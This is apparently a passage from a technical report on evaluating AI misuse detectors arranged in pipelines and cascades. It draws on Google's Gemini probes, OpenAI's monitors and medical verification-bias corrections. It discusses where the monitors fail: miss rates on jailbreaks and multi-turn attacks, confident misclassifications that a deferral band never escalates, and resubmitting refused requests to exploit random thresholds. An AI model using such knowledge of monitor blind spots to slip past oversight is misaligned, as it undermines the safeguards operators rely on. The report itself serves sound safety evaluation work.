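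Attacks on weapons-related safeguards also don't show how often two detectors raise false alarms on the same ordinary requests. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers it was compared with. An operator could measure the overlap in false alarms on a collection such as WildChat, where running every detector is easy, but would need a large sample because a refusal rate of 0.1% means each detector flags only one conversation in a thousand.

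### Google's two thresholds

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that check prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in its Gemini products. They evaluated the cascade on test sets, not live traffic, so their results show how such a cascade performs but not what Google's logs contain.

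The cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes prompts that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those that score at or above the upper one. Only prompts that score between the two go to a language model, whose verdict replaces the probe's. At the operating point that Kramár and colleagues highlight, the cascade sends about 8% of prompts to the language model, although one of their appendices gives the share as about 3%.

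The next table gives the error rates of the selected probe and of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. Each detector ran alone on every prompt.

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts wrongly flagged* | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests inside very long prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Legitimate security conversations over several turns | 11.48% | 19.67% |
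| *Harmful prompts missed* | | |
| Short attack requests | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attack requests inside long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attack conversations over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Flash makes fewer mistakes than the probe on ordinary prompts and misses about half as many of the multi-turn and automated attacks, but the probe is better on legitimate security questions and known jailbreaks. Some of the test sets are small. The percentages for legitimate multi-turn conversations are consistent with a set of only 61, in which case one detector raised 7 false alarms and the other 12.

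An operator can't determine from these rates how the two detectors would perform together. Each detector misses 8.58% of short attack requests, so the share that gets past both could be anything from zero to 8.58%. Google's team needed both detectors' outputs on every validation prompt to choose its thresholds, so it had the data to calculate how often both missed the same attack.

Kramár and colleagues compared the methods by a weighted average of these error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as misses. The probe scored 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. The cascade did better than either while sending only a small share of prompts to Flash, so it clearly costs less than running Flash on every prompt. Its lead over Flash alone is uncertain, because the margins of error are wide and overlap, and the team used the test data to help choose the operating point.

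### Accuracy inside the band

When they calculate error bars, Kramár and colleagues approximate the cascade's error rate as a weighted average of its parts' error rates. They weight the probe's overall error by the share of prompts it decides and the language model's overall error by the share it receives. With 8% deferred, this gives 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or about 2.6%. The cascade's measured error was below 2.04%, which is lower than any weighted average of the two rates could be. The approximation may be good enough for error bars, but it leaves out the reduction in error from combining the two classifiers, which is the reason for building a cascade.

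The correct calculation uses the probe's error rate outside the band and the language model's error rate inside it. In an invented case, 800 of 10,000 prompts fall in the band. If the probe classified every prompt on its own, it would get 260 wrong, including 160 in the band, where its output is inconclusive. The language model on its own would get 200 wrong, including 80 in the band. The cascade makes the probe's 100 errors outside the band and the model's 80 inside it, for a total of 180, which is fewer than either detector would make alone.

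In this case, the model misclassifies 2% of all prompts but 10% of those in the band. An operator with only the cascade's log and good labels would see the 10% and might conclude that the model classifies poorly. If the prompts that are hard for the probe were easy for the model, the log would instead understate the model's overall error rate. We can't tell from the band alone which case applies.

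Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, provide evidence that the ranking of a cascade's detectors can reverse on the items it defers. They paired a probe with a weak language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on four collections of text. The task was to recognise high-stakes interactions, which is related to but different from detecting harmful ones. For each item, they took the probability the model gave to the correct answer and subtracted the probability the probe gave to it. A negative result means that replacing the probe's score with the model's makes the prediction worse for that item.

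The table compares this advantage on all items with the advantage on two sets of items selected for deferral. The first set contains the items on which the probe was least certain, judged by how close its score was to the middle of the batch. The second set was selected using another probe, trained to predict where the language model would help.

| Collection | All items | Probe least certain | Chosen by the second probe |
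|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about online harm | −0.147 | +0.140 | +0.233 |
| Clinical notes | −0.182 | −0.230 | +0.057 |
| Doctor–patient dialogues | −0.290 | −0.048 | +0.112 |
| Use of software tools | −0.098 | +0.072 | +0.231 |

On average, the language model was worse than the probe in all four collections, but it was better on the items that the second probe selected. An operator who saw only those items would wrongly conclude that the model was the better detector overall.

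Selecting by uncertainty, which is closer to what Google's band does, had less predictable effects. It turned the model's disadvantage into an advantage in two collections, reduced the disadvantage in a third, and increased it on clinical notes. So there is no general rule for adjusting the model's performance in the band to get its overall performance.

These figures measure the model's advantage over the probe, not the model's accuracy. Some of the change must come from the probe, which is likely to do worse where it is uncertain. The figures still show that a comparison made on deferred items may not hold for the rest.

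Pona and colleagues also give an example of a mistake that a band can't catch. A user asked a chatbot for the best way to damage someone's car, and the probe rated the conversation low-stakes with high confidence. A stronger language model correctly rated it high-stakes, but a rule that defers only uncertain cases would not have sent the conversation to that model. In a live cascade, the log would contain a low probe score and a pass, as it does for harmless conversations. To train the second probe to find such cases, the researchers first needed both detectors' scores on labelled items, including those an ordinary cascade would not have deferred.

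### Would random thresholds reveal the missing verdicts?

Methods that correct for missing verdicts usually require positivity, meaning that every kind of item has a nonzero chance of having its verdict observed. With fixed thresholds, the probe score determines whether a prompt reaches the language model. Prompts that score outside the band never reach it, so positivity fails for them.

Appendix E of Google's paper considers thresholds that vary at random, for a different purpose. Each pair of thresholds has its own cost and error rate. An operator whose budget falls between the costs of two pairs can flip a weighted coin for each prompt to choose which pair to use. Since the operator knows the coin's weight, this might seem to give each prompt a known chance of a second verdict.

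Flipping a coin to choose between two pairs of thresholds lets the operator estimate the language model's missing verdicts for only some prompts. Suppose the coin is fair, one pair defers scores between 0.4 and 0.6 to the language model, and the other defers scores between 0.3 and 0.7. A prompt that scores 0.5 always reaches the model. Prompts that score 0.35 or 0.65 reach it half the time, so the operator can use the observed verdicts to estimate the missing ones. A prompt that scores 0.1 or 0.9 never reaches it. The coin flip therefore helps only with scores between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.7, and gives no information about the confident passes and flags, which make up most of the traffic.

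The operator could fix this by giving some weight to a policy that defers every prompt to Flash. But the appendix mixes only policies with the lowest error rate for their cost, which excludes this one because it costs far more than the best cascade without reducing the measured error.

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues highlight is deterministic. They show that a single fixed pair of thresholds can always achieve the lowest error, so randomising is worthwhile only for hitting a particular budget. They also warn that randomising may be a bad idea in a safety system, because a user could resubmit a refused request until a random draw let it through. That objection doesn't apply to an audit that runs the remaining detectors on randomly chosen requests without changing the original decisions.

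### Which verdicts each design hides

The logs of a halting pipeline lack the second detector's verdicts on requests that the first one flags, while the logs of an escalation cascade lack its verdicts on requests that the first one passes. The next table shows how much this matters for the two detectors and the million correctly labelled requests in the constructed example. In the escalation cascade, B makes the final decision on the requests that A flags.

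| | Halting pipeline | Escalation cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Requests B checks | 989,210 that A passed | 10,790 that A flagged |
| Recall of the whole system | 88% | 72% |
| B's recall on what it checked | 40% | 90% |
| B's false positive rate on what it checked | 0.5% | 50% |
| B's true recall, as far as the log can tell | 8% to 88% | 72% to 92% |
| B's true false positive rate, as far as the log can tell | 0.5% to 1.5% | 0.5% to 99.5% |

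B's true recall is 80% and its true false positive rate is 1%. The halting log understates B's recall, but the cascade's log overstates it because, in the cascade, B receives only the harmful requests that A flagged.

The ranges in the last two rows are nearly reversed. In the escalation cascade, B sees 80% of the harmful requests but only 1% of the harmless ones, so the log narrows B's recall to a 20-point range and leaves its false positive rate almost completely unconstrained. An operator considering B for screening all traffic would need to know that false positive rate.

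The operator can calculate the narrower range for recall only with labels for the requests that A passed, and no second detector has processed those requests.

Above the upper threshold, Google's design works like a halting pipeline. The probe's flag is final, so the log doesn't show whether the language model would have agreed. Below the lower threshold, the design works like an escalation cascade, and the log doesn't show what the model would have caught. Even with perfect labels, an operator couldn't calculate the total overlap between the probe and the model, or how many more harmful prompts the model would catch if it checked everything the probe passed. In Anthropic's design, the classifier still checks exchanges with high probe scores, so the log lacks only its verdicts on low-scoring ones.

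OpenAI's monitor also escalates, but its first tier checks for a topic instead of harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a fast classifier decides whether content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether it falls into a dangerous category and should be blocked. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity, but its account of the safeguards doesn't give recall for either tier. The jailbreak tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concern the main model with its production safeguards switched off, so they don't measure the monitor.

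The 2025 card gives recall for each tier, 96.0% for the topic classifier and 83.8% for the reasoning model. Their product, about 80%, isn't the monitor's recall, because the first figure is the share of biology-related content that the classifier recognises, and dangerous content may be easier or harder to recognise than biology in general. OpenAI measured the classifier's recall on data resembling production traffic, with machine-generated labels, after choosing a threshold to give at least 95% recall.

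The second figure comes from a deliberately difficult set that biology experts labelled by hand. It includes borderline cases and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the reasoning model had missed. The current version would probably score higher on a typical sample of dangerous content. To measure the monitor's recall, OpenAI would have to take one representative set of dangerous content, count how much the first tier escalates, and then count how much of that the second tier blocks.

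## Cancer imaging with selective biopsies: reweighting for what was not observed

Verification bias arises when the patients who have a biopsy are mostly those with positive tests. Since 1983, medical researchers have had a simple correction for it, which reweights the patients who had a biopsy so that they also represent those who didn't. The operator of a guard pipeline can use the same correction when reviewers have labelled only some of the requests, but the correction can't recover the outputs of detectors that the pipeline skipped.

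Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the problem with an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients scanned, 100 have abnormal results. Doctors strongly recommend a biopsy to these 100, and 75 agree. Another 40 have a biopsy despite a normal scan.

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease | No disease |
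|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

Among the 115 biopsied patients, the scan was abnormal in 50 of the 55 with the disease and normal in 35 of the 60 without it. An analyst who uses only these patients will calculate a sensitivity (recall) of 91% and a specificity of 58%, so the scan seems to miss very few cases and raise many false alarms.

Both figures are misleading because the biopsied patients aren't representative of all 500. They include three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans but only a tenth of those with normal scans, and every cancer the scan missed is in a patient with a normal scan.

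### The Begg and Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed estimating how common the disease is among biopsied patients with each scan result, then applying each rate to everyone with that result.

Of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans, 50 (66.7%) had the disease. Applying this rate to all 100 patients with abnormal scans gives about 67 with the disease and 33 without. Of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, 5 (12.5%) had the disease. Applying this rate to all 400 patients with normal scans gives 50 with the disease and 350 without.

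The estimated total is therefore about 117 patients with the disease, of whom the scan caught 67, for a sensitivity of 57%. Of the roughly 383 without the disease, 350 had normal scans, for a specificity of 91%. By the corrected estimates, the scan misses almost half of all cancers and rarely raises a false alarm, nearly the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias—Impact and Methods for Correction*, derives the method from Bayes' rule:

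sensitivity = P(disease | abnormal) × P(abnormal) / [P(disease | abnormal) × P(abnormal) + P(disease | normal) × P(normal)]

The shares of abnormal and normal scans, 20% and 80%, come from all 500 patients, while the two disease rates, 0.667 and 0.125, come from the biopsied patients. The formula gives (0.667 × 0.20) / (0.667 × 0.20 + 0.125 × 0.80), or 57%.

The scan's precision needs no correction. It is the disease rate among patients with abnormal scans, which is 67% before and after reweighting. The same holds for a guard's precision when reviewers read only a random selection of flagged requests. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* adds the condition that the test result alone must determine who gets verified. If doctors also consider other information about the patient, the estimated precision can be wrong too.

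### What the correction assumes

The method requires diagnoses to be missing at random, which means that whether a diagnosis is missing depends only on recorded facts. In the method's simplest form, the only such fact is the scan result, so among patients with the same result, those who had a biopsy must be as likely to have the disease as those who didn't.

This matters most for the 360 patients who had a normal scan and no biopsy. The correction assumes that 12.5% of them, or 45 people, have the disease. That would be reasonable if the programme had chosen the other 40 patients with normal scans for biopsy at random. But perhaps those 40 had biopsies because doctors felt lumps that nobody recorded. The disease would then probably be rarer among the 360. If only 2% of them had it, the scan's true sensitivity would be about 85%, and the corrected estimate of 57% would be further from the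 truth than the uncorrected 91%.

Alonzo applies the correction to a study in which selective follow-up is a serious concern. Doctors gave a heart ultrasound under stress to 487 emergency patients with chest pain. They then checked for coronary artery disease by angiography, an invasive X-ray of the heart's arteries, in 50 of the 80 patients who tested positive but only 28 of the 407 who tested negative. The correction lowers the test's estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24% and raises its estimated specificity from 65% to 94%.

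Of the 28 patients who had angiography after a negative test, 15 had the disease. The correction therefore assumes that more than half of the other 379 had it too. It seems more likely that doctors chose those 28 because something else about them was worrying, in which case the corrected sensitivity of 24% is too low. If only nine of the 379 had the disease, the sensitivity would be about 74% after all.

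The data can't show which of these is right, because that depends on the missing diagnoses, but the data do rule out some answers. Andrzej Kosinski and Huiman Barnhart proposed calculating every combination of sensitivity and specificity that the missing diagnoses could produce. In the cancer example, sensitivity could be as low as 12%, if all 360 unbiopsied patients with normal scans have the disease and none of the 25 with abnormal scans do, or as high as 94%, if the reverse is true.

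However, the uncorrected pair of 91% sensitivity and 58% specificity is impossible. The sensitivity can be that high only if almost none of the 360 have the disease, and in that case the specificity must be at least 89%. The uncorrected pair in the chest-pain study is also outside the possible region.

### Weights, imputation and doubly robust estimates

Inverse probability weighting gives the same result. It weights each biopsied patient by one divided by their probability of having a biopsy. Patients with abnormal scans had a 75% chance of a biopsy, so each biopsied one counts as 1.33 patients. Those with normal scans had a 10% chance, so each biopsied one counts as ten. The 50 detected cancers then stand for 67 and the five missed ones for 50, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 57%.

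When verification depends only on the test result, the two methods are the same calculation. Arifin and Yusof (2025) compared them in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, using simulated data with 24 combinations of sample size, prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and the average estimates were identical to three decimal places.

Weighting becomes more useful when other recorded facts, such as age or symptoms, also affect who gets a biopsy, because the analyst can estimate each patient's chance of verification from all of these facts together. Weighting is especially useful when the researchers chose patients for verification themselves, because they already know the probabilities. However, a patient who was verified despite having a very low chance of it gets a very large weight, so a few unusual patients can dominate the result.

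Multiple imputation fills in the missing diagnoses instead. In the cancer example, a program would randomly assign each unbiopsied patient a diagnosis, with about a 12.5% chance of disease if the scan was normal and about 67% if it was abnormal. The program repeats this many times, calculates sensitivity and specificity from each completed data set and averages the results. The variation between data sets shows how much uncertainty the missing diagnoses add. The method is convenient when the analyst has to account for several patient characteristics, because most statistical packages can do the imputation and the analyst can then use ordinary formulas for complete data.

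Weighting can go wrong if the analyst misjudges who gets verified, and imputation can go wrong if the analyst misjudges who has the disease. Doubly robust estimation uses both models and gives the right answer in large samples if either one is correct. It starts with a predicted probability of disease for every patient, and then uses the verified patients to correct the predictions:

estimated disease = prediction + (actual diagnosis − prediction) / probability of verification

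The second term applies only to verified patients. Suppose a poor model predicts that 5% of the 400 patients with normal scans have the disease, which is 20 patients. Among the 40 who had a biopsy, it predicts two cases, but there were five. Multiplying the shortfall of three by the weight of ten gives 30, and adding this to the 20 gives 50, the same estimate as before. If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero, so the wrong weights do not bias the estimate. Alonzo recommends this approach for tests with continuous scores.

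The second model does not protect against unrecorded reasons for verification, because both models use only recorded facts. One way to deal with such reasons is to assume how strong they are. In 1993, Xiao-Hua Zhou extended the Begg and Greenes method to cases where patients with the disease may be more likely to be verified than healthy patients with the same test result. The analyst has to supply the ratio between the two probabilities. In practice nobody knows this ratio, so it is sensible to try a range of values.

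In the cancer example, suppose that among patients with normal scans, those with the disease were three times as likely to have a biopsy as those without. The corrected sensitivity would then be 79%. If they were half as likely, it would be 43%.

Kosinski and Barnhart's regression method uses other tests or patient characteristics to estimate how the unknown diagnosis affected whether a patient was verified. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, tried it on a heart scan given to 2,688 patients, only 471 of whom had angiography. Uncorrected sensitivity was 97.5%. With age group taken into account, the Begg and Greenes method gave 84% and multiple imputation gave 82%. Kosinski and Barnhart's model, which allowed for unrecorded reasons for verification, gave 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 89%.

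The difference between 84% and 71% comes from what each method assumes about the missing diagnoses. The regression model includes a test of whether the diagnoses are missing at random, but the test is reliable only if the rest of the model is correct. It is better to avoid the problem by recording everything that influences verification, as Alonzo advises researchers planning a study.

### An advantage that came from a coding error

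Multiple imputation once seemed far more accurate than the Begg and Greenes method. *Multiple Imputation for Correcting Verification Bias* (Harel and Zhou, 2005) compared them on data from 900 women who had diaphanography, a test that looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of the women had a biopsy. The Begg and Greenes method gave a sensitivity of 28%, while five versions of multiple imputation gave about 71%. Harel and Zhou concluded that the Begg and Greenes method was badly underestimating the sensitivity.

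De Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited*, found that multiple imputation and the Begg and Greenes method gave similar results, and traced the previously reported difference to a computational error. Harel and Zhou (2008), in *Correction*, explained that their program had summed columns instead of rows, so the figures they had reported as sensitivity and specificity were predictive values. This can be checked from the counts, since 26 of the 37 women who had a positive test and a biopsy had cancer, a positive predictive value (precision) of 70%. After the correction, multiple imputation gave a sensitivity of 29% to 30%, compared with 29% for Begg and Greenes.

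The next table shows how closely the methods agree on three real data sets. Arifin and Yusof calculated the figures in their two papers, without using patient characteristics.

| Test | Patients | Verified | Verified cases the test missed | Uncorrected sensitivity | Begg and Greenes | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver scan | 650 | 344 | 27 | 89.5% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Diaphanography | 900 | 88 | 7 | 78.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% |
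| Heart scan | 2,688 | 471 | 5 | 97.5% | 81.9% | 80.3% |

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* found the same pattern in needle biopsies for breast cancer. Correction lowered estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86% with one method and 87% with the other. In all four cases, the choice between these two methods matters much less than whether to correct at all.

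Harel and Zhou maintained that their conclusions were still valid because they rested on simulations that the error hadn't affected. Part of multiple imputation's advantage in those simulations was in its confidence intervals. With 50 patients and a true sensitivity of 95%, the usual 95% interval for the Begg and Greenes estimate contained the true value only 33% of the time, while the intervals from the five versions of multiple imputation contained it 70% to 97% of the time. Multiple imputation's intervals were therefore more reliable, but the Begg and Greenes estimates were closer to the truth on average.

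Simulations have given conflicting results on which method is less biased when a disease is rare. Multiple imputation was less biased than the Begg and Greenes estimate in simulations that Harel and Zhou modelled on the diaphanography data, but more biased in Arifin and Yusof's simulations with a prevalence of 10%. With 1,000 patients and a true sensitivity of 90%, the Begg and Greenes estimate averaged 90% and multiple imputation 89%. With 200 patients the averages were about 83% and 79%, but these are hard to interpret because Arifin and Yusof discarded any simulated data set with an empty cell. The average was only about 87% even when every diagnosis was known.

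Alonzo cites a later comparison in which de Groot's group found that the methods perform similarly when the reasons for verification are simple. The group recommended multiple imputation when the reasons are complicated or unknown.

### When the test misses few verified cases

All of these methods multiply the few missed cases that researchers happen to find. In the cancer example, the 40 biopsies after normal scans found five cancers, and each one stands for ten. Cronin and Vickers show how the corrected sensitivity changes if those 40 biopsies find fewer:

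| Cancers found in the 40 biopsies | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sensitivity | 57% | 63% | 69% | 77% | 87% | 100% |

A different diagnosis for one patient out of 500 can move the estimate by more than ten percentage points, so differences of this size easily arise by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the disease rate among the 40 is 4% to 27%, which corresponds to sensitivities from about 80% down to about 40%.

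To see how often this matters, Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. The test gave a continuous score, so they measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. They set the true AUC to 0.75.

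They then hid most of the diagnoses, leaving about 10% of people with a known one. The chance of keeping a diagnosis rose with the test score, from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of scores to 34% in the highest. Because that chance depended only on the score, the diagnoses were missing at random and the correction's main assumption held exactly.

They first did this five times with the same 5,000 people. The corrected AUC was 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790. With all the diagnoses known, 99 people with the disease had scores below the median, but the five samples each contained between zero and four of these people. One research team could therefore have concluded that the test was excellent, and another studying the same population that it was almost worthless, depending on which few people happened to have a biopsy.

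The next table gives the results of 2,000 repetitions. The last two rows test whether the problem is the number of verified people or the lack of verified people with low scores.

| Share verified | Chance of verification, from lowest to highest tenth of scores | Average AUC | Middle 95% of estimates | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% throughout | 0.750 | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
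| 60% | 16% to 94.5% | 0.750 | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| 30% | 3% to 74% | 0.752 | 0.677–0.813 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.6% to 34% | 0.758 | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| 10%, spread more evenly | 6% to 14% | 0.751 | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
| 60%, almost none with low scores | 0% to 100% | 0.728 | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

In the fourth row, the average is very close to the true 0.75, so the correction has almost no bias. But the individual estimates vary so much that any one of them is nearly useless. Cronin and Vickers calculate that such a study of 5,000 people is about as precise as a fully verified study of 100. The last two rows show that who gets verified matters more than how many. Verifying 10% of people fairly evenly gave much better results than verifying 60% but almost nobody with a low score.

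Published studies have had the same problem. In one study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer, 122 of 435 women had the reference examination, which found no cases that the swab had missed. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. By contrast, a heart-scan study of 14,273 patients found 32 missed cases and reported a sensitivity of 65%. This would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40.

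Reporting a confidence interval helps, but the usual intervals are too narrow when there are few missed cases. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve this. If the swab study contained no missed cases, every resample will give a sensitivity of 100%.

### Labelling a random share of the passed requests

For missing labels, an operator can apply the Begg and Greenes correction directly. The pipeline's decision replaces the scan, and a reviewer's label replaces the biopsy. Unlike taking a biopsy, reading a stored request harms nobody, so reviewers can label a random sample of the requests the pipeline passed. The labels are then missing at random by design, and the operator knows the exact probability of selection.

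*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for validating algorithms that search health records for patients with a given condition. Clinicians read the records of every patient the algorithm flags and of a random sample of the rest. Each missed case in the sample is then weighted by the number of unflagged patients divided by the sample size. Tang and colleagues demonstrate the method on 3,336 patients, using an algorithm that detects breast cancer recurrence.

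In the earlier constructed example of two equal guards, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. The pipeline flags 15,865 requests, 880 of them harmful, and passes 984,135, including 120 harmful ones. If reviewers read every flagged request and a random sample of 10,000 passed ones, each harmful request in that sample represents about 98 harmful requests that passed.

The true recall of the pipeline is 88%. If the reviewers find one harmful request in the sample, the weighted estimate is 90%, close to the true value, while the unweighted estimate would be 880 of 881, or 99.9%. If they find two, the weighted estimate is 82%, and if they find three, it is 75%. About 29% of the time they will find none, which gives an estimate of 100%. The correction is sound, but harmful requests are so rare in passed traffic that even with 10,000 labels the operator still has the problem Cronin and Vickers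 described.

Tang and colleagues give an exact upper limit on the total number of missed cases even when a random sample contains none. Here the limit is 361 harmful requests among those the pipeline passed, so the operator can report that recall is probably at least 71%.

Reviewers can also sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as among requests scoring just below a detector's threshold. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, this improved precision when missed cases were concentrated among high-risk patients and made little difference otherwise. Every request must still have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If reviewers skip the lowest-scoring requests, the estimate doesn't cover harmful requests that score low on every detector.

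All of these calculations assume that the reviewer's label is correct, which is hard to defend when experts disagree about what counts as harmful.

### Why weighting can't recover a skipped verdict

Suppose instead that reviewers have labelled all million requests correctly and only B's verdicts are missing. In a sequential pipeline, B's verdict is missing exactly when A has flagged the request, and the log records A's flag. The assumption that verdicts are missing at random, which causes so much trouble in medicine, therefore holds automatically here.

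This assumption doesn't hold in a parallel pipeline that cancels unfinished guards, because whether B's verdict is logged depends on the verdict itself. Weighting would then give a wrong answer even where some of B's verdicts exist.

The sequential pipeline violates positivity, the requirement that every case have a nonzero chance of being observed. Patients with normal scans had a one-in-ten chance of a biopsy, so each one biopsied could represent ten. But a harmful request that A flags has no chance of reaching B. Its weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined, and the log has no request to apply a weight to.

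Splitting B's recall into two parts shows what is missing:

B's recall = (share of harmful requests that A flags) × (B's recall on those) + (share that A passes) × (B's recall on those)

| Term | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests that A flags | 80% | Log and labels |
| B's recall on the harmful requests A flags | ? (truly 90%) | Only new runs of B |
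| Share of harmful requests that A passes | 20% | Log and labels |
| B's recall on the harmful requests A passes | 40% | Log and labels |

With the known values, the sum is 0.80 × ? + 0.08. The Begg and Greenes method would estimate the unknown value from harmful requests that A flagged and B also checked, but there are none.

Software may still return a number by dropping the items whose weight is undefined. The remaining 200 harmful requests then each have a weight of one. B caught 80 of them, so the reweighted recall is 40%, the same as the uncorrected figure.

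Multiple imputation would fill in B's verdicts on the 800 harmful requests that A flagged, but the model can be fitted only to requests that A passed. If the model leaves out A's verdict, it will impute a 40% catch rate for those 800 as well, and the overall estimate will again be 40%. If it uses a prior in which every catch rate for those 800 is equally likely, the average estimate will be 48%, and the separate imputations will range from 8% to 88%, the same limits that the log gives without any correction.

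Doubly robust estimation fails too, because its correction term also divides by the probability of seeing B's verdict. That leaves only the prediction model, and there is no data to check its predictions for requests that A flagged. Models for verdicts that are missing for unrecorded reasons don't help either, because the log already records why B's verdict is missing.

Having no verdicts from B on the requests A flagged is worse than finding no missed cases in a random sample. Reviewers who find nothing harmful in a random sample of 10,000 passed requests have learned that harmful requests are rare among those that pass, and they can learn more by reading more. Another year of the same traffic would still tell the operator nothing about what B's missing verdicts would be. Cronin and Vickers similarly advise researchers studying a blood test for prostate cancer not to calculate corrected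 estimates for test levels below which no man has a biopsy.

Some methods produce an estimate anyway by using outside information. Arifin and Yusof mention one that uses a prior estimate of how common the disease is when nobody with a negative test gets verified. If an operator with labels only for flagged requests did the same, the recall estimate would depend heavily on the assumed prevalence. The pipeline caught 880 harmful requests, so its estimated recall is 88% if the operator assumes that 0.1% of traffic is harmful, and 44% if the operator assumes 0.2%.

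An operator might also extrapolate from A's scores. B may catch more of the harmful requests that score just below A's threshold than of those that score far below it. If that trend continues above the threshold, B's recall on the requests A flags must be well above 40%. The extrapolation is plausible for requests just above the threshold, because they probably resemble those just below. For requests that A flags with high confidence, it is a guess, because B has never run on requests with scores that high.

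In an escalation cascade, the unknown term is B's recall on the harmful requests that A passes. The sum becomes 0.72 + 0.20 × ?, and the range for B's overall recall is narrower because the unknown is multiplied by 0.20 instead of 0.80.

To restore positivity, the operator has to run B on a random sample of the requests that A flags. Sampling even 1% of them would make the correction possible, with each sampled request given a weight of 100. In the example, that is about 108 extra runs of B per million requests. Only about eight of those requests would be harmful, so whether B caught or missed a single one would change B's estimated recall by ten percentage points.

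## Prostate screening with several tests: comparing detectors when only positives are checked

An operator choosing between two detectors mainly needs to know which one catches more harmful requests, and can find this out without knowing the exact recall of either. Medical researchers can make such comparisons with what Alonzo and Kittelson (2006), in *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests*, call the paired screen-positive design. Everyone takes every screening test, but only people who test positive on at least one get the reference test. To compare guards the same way, an operator runs every detector on the same requests and has reviewers read only those that at least one detector flags, so nobody has to search the passed traffic for rare harmful requests.

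### Three screening tests and one biopsy

A British study of prostate cancer screening, IP1-PROSTAGRAM, used this design. *Population-Based Prostate Cancer Screening With Magnetic Resonance Imaging or Ultrasonography* (Eldred-Evans, Burak and colleagues, 2021) reports that 2,034 men were invited and 408, aged 50 to 69, joined. The study offered each man a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a short MRI scan and an ultrasound scan. Specialists scored each scan from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as positive.

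The researchers advised a man to have a biopsy if any of his three tests was positive. They told him only that at least one was positive, so his decision to have the biopsy or withdraw couldn't depend on which one.

The biopsies found 17 clinically significant cancers (those above a set grade) and 20 lower-grade cancers, which don't require treatment. In the table, a false positive is a man who tested positive but whose biopsy showed no clinically significant cancer.

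| | PSA | MRI, 3 or more | MRI, 4 or more | Ultrasound, 3 or more | Ultrasound, 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who tested positive | 40 | 72 | 43 | 96 | 52 |
| Significant cancers found | 7 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| False positives | 29 | 51 | 27 | 76 | 42 |
| Withdrew before biopsy | 4 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Recall relative to PSA | 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate relative to PSA | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

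At the lower threshold, MRI found twice as many significant cancers as PSA but raised 1.8 times as many false alarms. At the higher threshold, it found 1.6 times as many cancers as PSA and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

The researchers could evaluate the higher threshold because they had advised a biopsy for everyone who scored 3 or more. They couldn't have evaluated a threshold of 2 in the same way, because men who scored 2 had a biopsy only if another test was positive. Likewise, an operator with labels only for flagged requests can work out what a stricter threshold would do, but not a looser one.

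### Why the ratio survives

Nobody knows how many of the 408 men had a significant cancer, because almost none of those with three negative tests had a biopsy. Call the unknown number *H*. Then:

cancers found by MRI = *H* × MRI's recall

cancers found by PSA = *H* × PSA's recall

Dividing the first line by the second cancels *H*, so the ratio of the cancers found, 14 to 7, estimates the ratio of the two recalls. The same reasoning applies to false positives, with the unknown number of men without significant cancer in place of *H*.

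Schatzkin, Connor and Taylor derived both ratios in 1987, and Margaret Pepe and Todd Alonzo developed the method further in 2001. The method doesn't require the tests' errors to be independent.

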